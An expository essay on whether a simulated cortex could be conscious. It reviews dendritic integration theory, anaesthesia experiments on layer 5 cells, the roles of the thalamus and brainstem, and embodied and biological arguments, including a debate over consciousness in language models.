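Brain injuries rarely show whether the damaged part generates experience or supports another part that does. Coma after damage to the upper brainstem, for example, would be expected whether the brainstem generates experience itself or keeps the cortex active so that the cortex can generate it. Telling these apart would require removing the brainstem while preserving all its effects on the cortex. No surgeon can do this, and the patient could not report the result anyway, because the commands for speech pass through the brainstem. Simulating only the cortex,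 with good substitute input, amounts to the same experiment and has the same problem of finding out the result.

### Two inputs to one cell

Dendritic integration theory, which Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum set out in 2020, is about the large pyramidal cells of layer 5. Each has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that rises to layer 1, where it branches into a tuft.

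Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* that the two ends of the cell receive different signals. The basal dendrites receive signals from lower cortical areas and from the parts of the thalamus that relay sensory signals. The tuft receives signals from higher cortical areas and from the higher-order thalamus, whose nuclei get much of their input from the cortex. In the touch system of rats and mice, the higher-order nucleus is the posteromedial nucleus, or POm.

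If the dendrite were a passive cable, a signal arriving in the tuft would mostly fade before it reached the cell body. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe how the signal can still affect the cell body. Several inputs on one thin branch can set off a local surge of voltage, called an NMDA spike after the receptor involved. A few of these together can open calcium channels near the point where the main trunk divides, and the resulting calcium spike makes the cell body fire a burst. A burst is most likely when both ends of the cell receive input at about the same time, so it can signal that sensory input fits the context supplied by the rest of the brain.

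According to the theory, the two ends of the cell are coupled during consciousness, and activity in the tuft strongly affects the cell's output. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, they are uncoupled. The cell can still fire in response to its basal input, which would explain why an anaesthetised animal's sensory cortex still responds to stimuli.

### The anaesthesia experiment

Suzuki and Larkum tested the coupling in mice. They made the layer 5 cells sensitive to light and built a small optical probe that illuminated only the tufts. In awake mice, a flash quickly made the cells fire. Under isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, the same flash produced few spikes or none.

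They then looked for the mechanism in awake mice. Blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors uncoupled the cells as the anaesthetics had, and so did blocking one class of acetylcholine receptor. Both kinds of receptor start chemical reactions inside the cell, whereas faster receptors open a channel directly. Silencing POm also uncoupled the cells, which suggests that the higher-order thalamus helps keep them coupled. Blocking noradrenaline receptors did not uncouple them.

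In another laboratory, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) compared several types of cortical cell in mice. Their paper, *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that only the layer 5 pyramidal cells consistently synchronized their activity under anaesthesia. According to Suzuki and Aru, activity in these cells' tufts went out of sync with activity in their cell bodies at the same time, and both changes coincided with the loss and return of consciousness.

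This evidence makes the layer 5 cells a good place to look for the effects of anaesthetics, but it doesn't establish that uncoupling causes unconsciousness. The mice stayed awake when Suzuki and Larkum used the receptor blockers to uncouple these cells in a patch of cortex. This is compatible with the theory if that patch stopped contributing to experience, but the experiment measured spikes and didn't test whether the mice could still feel a touch.

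An earlier experiment by Naoya Takahashi and colleagues, which Aru and colleagues discuss, did test what mice could detect. The mice learned to lick when they felt a faint movement of a whisker. Calcium signals in the tufts predicted which movements they would notice, and changing the activity of the tufts changed how well they detected them. Activating the tufts also made the mice lick when nothing had touched them. Aru and colleagues suggest, in what they call a bold interpretation, that the mice felt an illusory touch, but the mice may simply have become more inclined to lick.

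### Is the thalamus part of the loop or only a switch?

In 2019 Aru and colleagues seem to have treated the thalamus as a constituent of consciousness. Cells in the lower part of layer 5 send signals to the higher-order thalamus, whose axons spread over much of the cortex and return to the tufts. A burst in a few columns could therefore influence the whole system. From this they made the strong prediction that cortical processing is unconscious unless layer 5 cells connect it with the higher-order thalamus.

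In a later account, Suzuki and Aru allow that the thalamus may play a smaller role. They call the metabotropic receptors on the apical dendrites the "switch of consciousness" and suggest that structures below the cortex may matter mainly for their effects on the cortex. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus has only partly restored consciousness in patients and in anaesthetised monkeys. In another study, activating acetylcholine receptors in the prefrontal cortex sped up waking from anaesthesia. Suzuki and Aru present the idea as speculation, but if it is right, the thalamus is an enabling condition, and a modeller could activate the simulated receptors without including a thalamus.

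The thalamus may also carry signals from one cortical area to another. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which activity spread from the primary to the secondary touch cortex through the thalamus, and chemically disabling the thalamic nucleus stopped the spread. If relaying signals were all the thalamus contributed, a direct connection that delivered the same signals at the same times should work just as well.

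### The theory applied to the 2024 somatosensory model

The 2024 somatosensory model contains the cells that the theory is about but lacks most of what the theory connects them to.

| What the theory calls for | 2024 somatosensory model |
|---|---|
| Layer 5 cells with working apical dendrites | Present and checked against recordings |
| NMDA receptors at excitatory synapses | Present |
| Context from higher cortical areas | Missing, since all its areas are primary touch areas |
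| Input from the higher-order thalamus | One-way fibres, apparently too weak where they reach layer 5 |
| Metabotropic receptors that couple the two ends | Not described |
| Signals from layer 5 back to the thalamus | Missing |

Isbister and colleagues checked the simulated dendrites fairly directly. They measured how much a synaptic signal weakens along a dendrite and how much a spike weakens as it travels back from the cell body. Both measurements agreed with recordings from real cells.

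The 2024 model added fibres from POm, whereas the 2015 column had fibres only from the nucleus that relays touch. To test the new connections, the team compared the relative sizes of the responses they produced with measurements from slices in which light had activated thalamic fibres. The comparison suggested that the model's POm input to excitatory cells in layer 5 was too weak relative to the other POm connections. In the theory, this pathway keeps the cells coupled. Strengthening it would not be enough to reproduce the coupling, because the model's excitatory synapses have only AMPA and NMDA components, and the coupling in mice depended on metabotropic receptors.

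A more basic problem is that the team injects the substitute input at the cell body, although many of the axons missing from the model would end in layer 1, on the tufts. A simulated layer 5 cell can therefore fire at a realistic rate while its tuft contributes very little. Much the same is true of layer 5 cells in an anaesthetised mouse, so a good match in firing rates does not show whether the simulated cells are in a waking state.

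Modellers could test this by repeating the mouse experiment in simulation. They would inject current into the tufts of the simulated cells, count the spikes at the cell bodies, and see whether the count was closer to that of the awake or the anaesthetised mice. They could then move the substitute input from the cell bodies to the tufts and imitate the metabotropic receptors by changing the properties of the dendrites. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* already applies a detailed model to a related question. It simulates the cortical currents behind an electrical signal associated with noticing a sound, and its results are consistent with dendritic integration theory.

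Even after these repairs, the model would not satisfy anyone who thinks the loop through the thalamus is part of consciousness. Neither would the idealised cortical simulation, although its layer 5 cells would have every receptor and an experimenter could supply the chemicals that keep them coupled. The simulation would be a candidate for consciousness if the thalamus only switches this coupling on and off, but not if experience requires the cortex and the thalamus to act on each other.

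### Why one-way input is not a loop

Several older theories also make consciousness depend on two-way signalling between the cortex and the thalamus. For example, one simulation of a cortex could be connected in both directions to a simulated thalamus, while a second simulation of the same cortex receives a recording of the spikes that this thalamus sent. If both start in the same state and use the same random numbers, every cortical neuron fires at the same times in both. Only the first meets the theories' requirement, because in the second the cortex cannot affect the thalamic spikes.

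If someone silenced a group of layer 5 cells, the thalamus in the first simulation would send different signals to the cortex, while in the second the recorded spikes would arrive as before.

Anyone who thinks Gidon's volunteer stops seeing green when electrodes take over her neurons already accepts that such dependence can matter. But the second simulation still has millions of neurons that respond to one another. To rule out consciousness in it, supporters of these theories need to explain why the loops within the cortex are not enough.

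Aru and colleagues list evidence that the thalamus is special. Some of its neurons start to fire faster about ten seconds before an animal's brain waves change from deep sleep to waking. At sleep onset, the human thalamus becomes less active before the cortex does. Stimulating one of its nuclei woke mice from both sleep and anaesthesia. This shows that the thalamus helps to control whether an animal is awake, as an enabling condition would. Aru and colleagues also acknowledge an opposing view, that anaesthetics affect the thalamus only as a result of affecting the cortex.

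If the loop is a constituent of consciousness, a simulated thalamus would help only if it included a higher-order nucleus that received signals from layer 5 cells and sent signals back to their tufts. The tufts would also need receptors that could couple the two ends of each cell. Hill and Tononi's model has a two-way loop but no dendrites, and the Blue Brain thalamus does not include the higher-order nucleus POm. Joining the Blue Brain thalamus to a simulated cortex would therefore create a different loop from the one that dendritic integration theory describes.

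An idealised simulation with the proper connections should satisfy a theory that requires only a thalamocortical loop, provided that simulated neurons can act on one another in the way needed for consciousness. The simulated thalamus would still need something to keep it in its waking state. In an animal, much of that control comes from the brainstem.

### Does feeling begin in the brainstem?

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that the basic form of consciousness arises in the upper brainstem. An animal has to weigh its needs against its surroundings and the actions open to it. Information about all three comes together in the upper brainstem, and Merker thought this gave the animal a single point of view from which to act. On his account, the cortex adds detail to conscious experience but is not needed for it.

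Part of his evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. Some of them smile, laugh and respond differently to familiar people. Suzuki and Aru, who favour cortical theories of consciousness, concede that cats and rats without a cortex behave much like intact animals, and that epilepsy patients have remained conscious after surgeons removed large parts of their cortex. Sceptics reply that such behaviour may be unconscious, and that a brain developing without a cortex may reorganise itself.

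Even if all these children and animals are conscious, this shows only that a cortex is not necessary for consciousness. A cortex without a brainstem might still be conscious. Ruling out consciousness in a cortex-only simulation requires the further claim that the cortex cannot have experiences of its own.

In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that the most basic experiences are feelings, through which an animal senses how well it is meeting its needs. Being short of air feels bad because it takes the body away from the conditions it needs to survive, and breathing again brings relief. Solms traces these feelings to the upper brainstem, especially the periaqueductal grey, a region where signals about different needs meet. In his view, sights and sounds become conscious when this feeling extends to them, so the cortex depends on the brainstem for its consciousness.

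If Solms is right, arousal is itself a felt state, as well as something that adjusts cortical activity through chemicals the brainstem releases. The acetylcholine setting in the 2015 column reproduces part of that chemical effect, but the column has no needs, so nothing in the simulation registers whether things are going well or badly.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that feelings arise from a continuous exchange between the nervous system and the body's interior. Nuclei in the brainstem receive signals from the organs and the blood and send back commands that change the organs' condition, which changes the next signals. In his account, the living body is part of the feeling. Supplying the cortex with a recorded heartbeat would leave out the exchange, because the recording could not respond to commands.

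Neuroscientists who see the cortex as the seat of consciousness reply that the brainstem is an enabling condition. They point out that damage to part of the cortex may remove only the experience of colour or motion, as Koch noted, while damage to the upper brainstem can remove all experience at once, much as cutting the power blanks a television. Suzuki and Aru add that the brainstem nuclei associated with consciousness project widely to the cortex, where they may act by coupling the two ends of each layer 5 cell.

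The pattern of injuries does not settle the matter, because all experience would also disappear at once if every experience were built on a feeling generated in the brainstem. The cortical reply explains why particular experiences depend on particular cortical areas, but Merker and Solms can also explain this by treating the cortex as a source of content.

Even if the reply is correct, a cortex-only simulation would probably have strange experiences. Without signals from inside a body, a touch might feel neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A person in a flotation tank still has a beating heart and a body that the brain regulates, so their experience is not a good guide to the simulation's.

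### Would a simulated body be enough?

Embodied theories treat the body as more than a source of signals for the brain. In the enactive version, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in 1991, experience is part of how an organism copes with its surroundings. In Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's related account of perception, feeling that a sponge is soft consists largely in knowing how it would give way when pressed. Such knowledge would be useless to the simulated cortex, because its thalamic spikes arrive at preset times regardless of its activity.

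Ned Block objects that these theories mistake a cause of experience for a part of it. The body shapes what people perceive, but a dreamer can have vivid experiences while almost every muscle is paralysed. A supporter can answer that dreamers draw on skills they acquired by moving. An idealised copy of an adult animal's cortex might inherit some of those skills, but the 2015 column could not, because it never belonged to any animal.

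If experience requires only that movement and sensation affect each other, a simulated body could be enough. Modellers could give a virtual rat whiskers that moved when its layer 5 cells fired and sent signals back when they touched something. They would also have to simulate the brainstem and spinal cord, through which the cortex controls muscles, so the simulation would no longer be of the cortex alone.

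Diego Cosmelli and Thompson made a similar point in 2010 about the philosophers' brain in a vat. To keep a living brain working normally, the vat would have to regulate its blood chemistry, respond to its outgoing signals and send suitable signals back. They argued that such a vat would be a substitute body. The surgeons' isolated cortex would also need such equipment to function normally. Substitute input for the Blue Brain models can be much simpler because simulated neurons do not die if the input is wrong.

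This difference matters to theories that tie consciousness to life. The paper by Aru, Larkum and Shine is mainly a case against consciousness in language models, the programs behind chatbots, but its arguments also apply to simulated cortex. One argument is that an organism's senses give it a world that matters to it, while a language model receives only text. The spikes that reach the simulated cortex are closer to real sensation than text is, but they don't bear on the needs of any creature. Another argument is that language models have nothing like the thalamocortical system. The Blue Brain models come closer, since they at least have the layer 5 cells.

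Aru, Larkum and Shine's third argument is that consciousness may depend on how living things are organised, from the chemistry inside cells up to the whole animal. An organism and each of its cells must keep themselves going or die. This, they say, gives an organism "skin in the game", which a program does not have. They compare consciousness with the reactions by which cells obtain energy, much as Searle compared it with digestion. They do not claim that only living things can be conscious or that no software ever could be. They worry that by leaving out everything below the level of networks, engineers may have left out consciousness as well.

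*How in the world are we ever supposed to know if machines can be conscious?* is a reply to an early version of the paper, posted on the forum LessWrong. It objects that, although a program cannot reproduce everything a living thing does, Aru, Larkum and Shine give no reason to think that consciousness is among the things it leaves out. The objection resembles the one to Searle's pizza example.

This is a fair objection to the 2023 paper, which mostly presents a possibility as worth taking seriously. In later work on biological computationalism, Aru and Milinkovic try to give the missing reason. If they are right, adding a simulated body to a neocortex simulation on an ordinary computer would not help make it conscious.

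One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested giving a program something to lose by putting it in a robot that could be destroyed or had to find its own energy, or more simply in a simulated environment. The essay's author replied that Aru, Larkum and Shine require more than this, because they mean a system that depends on biological processes at every level from the cell up. A virtual rat that could starve would not meet this condition, since its death would change the computer's memory but the machine would keep running.

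In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, and making them regulate their own condition. They thought that such machines might have an equivalent of feeling. If a simulated cortex controlled one of these robots, and damage to the robot could also shut down the computer, the system would have something real to lose, unlike a virtual animal. It would still not maintain itself cell by cell, as a living animal does.
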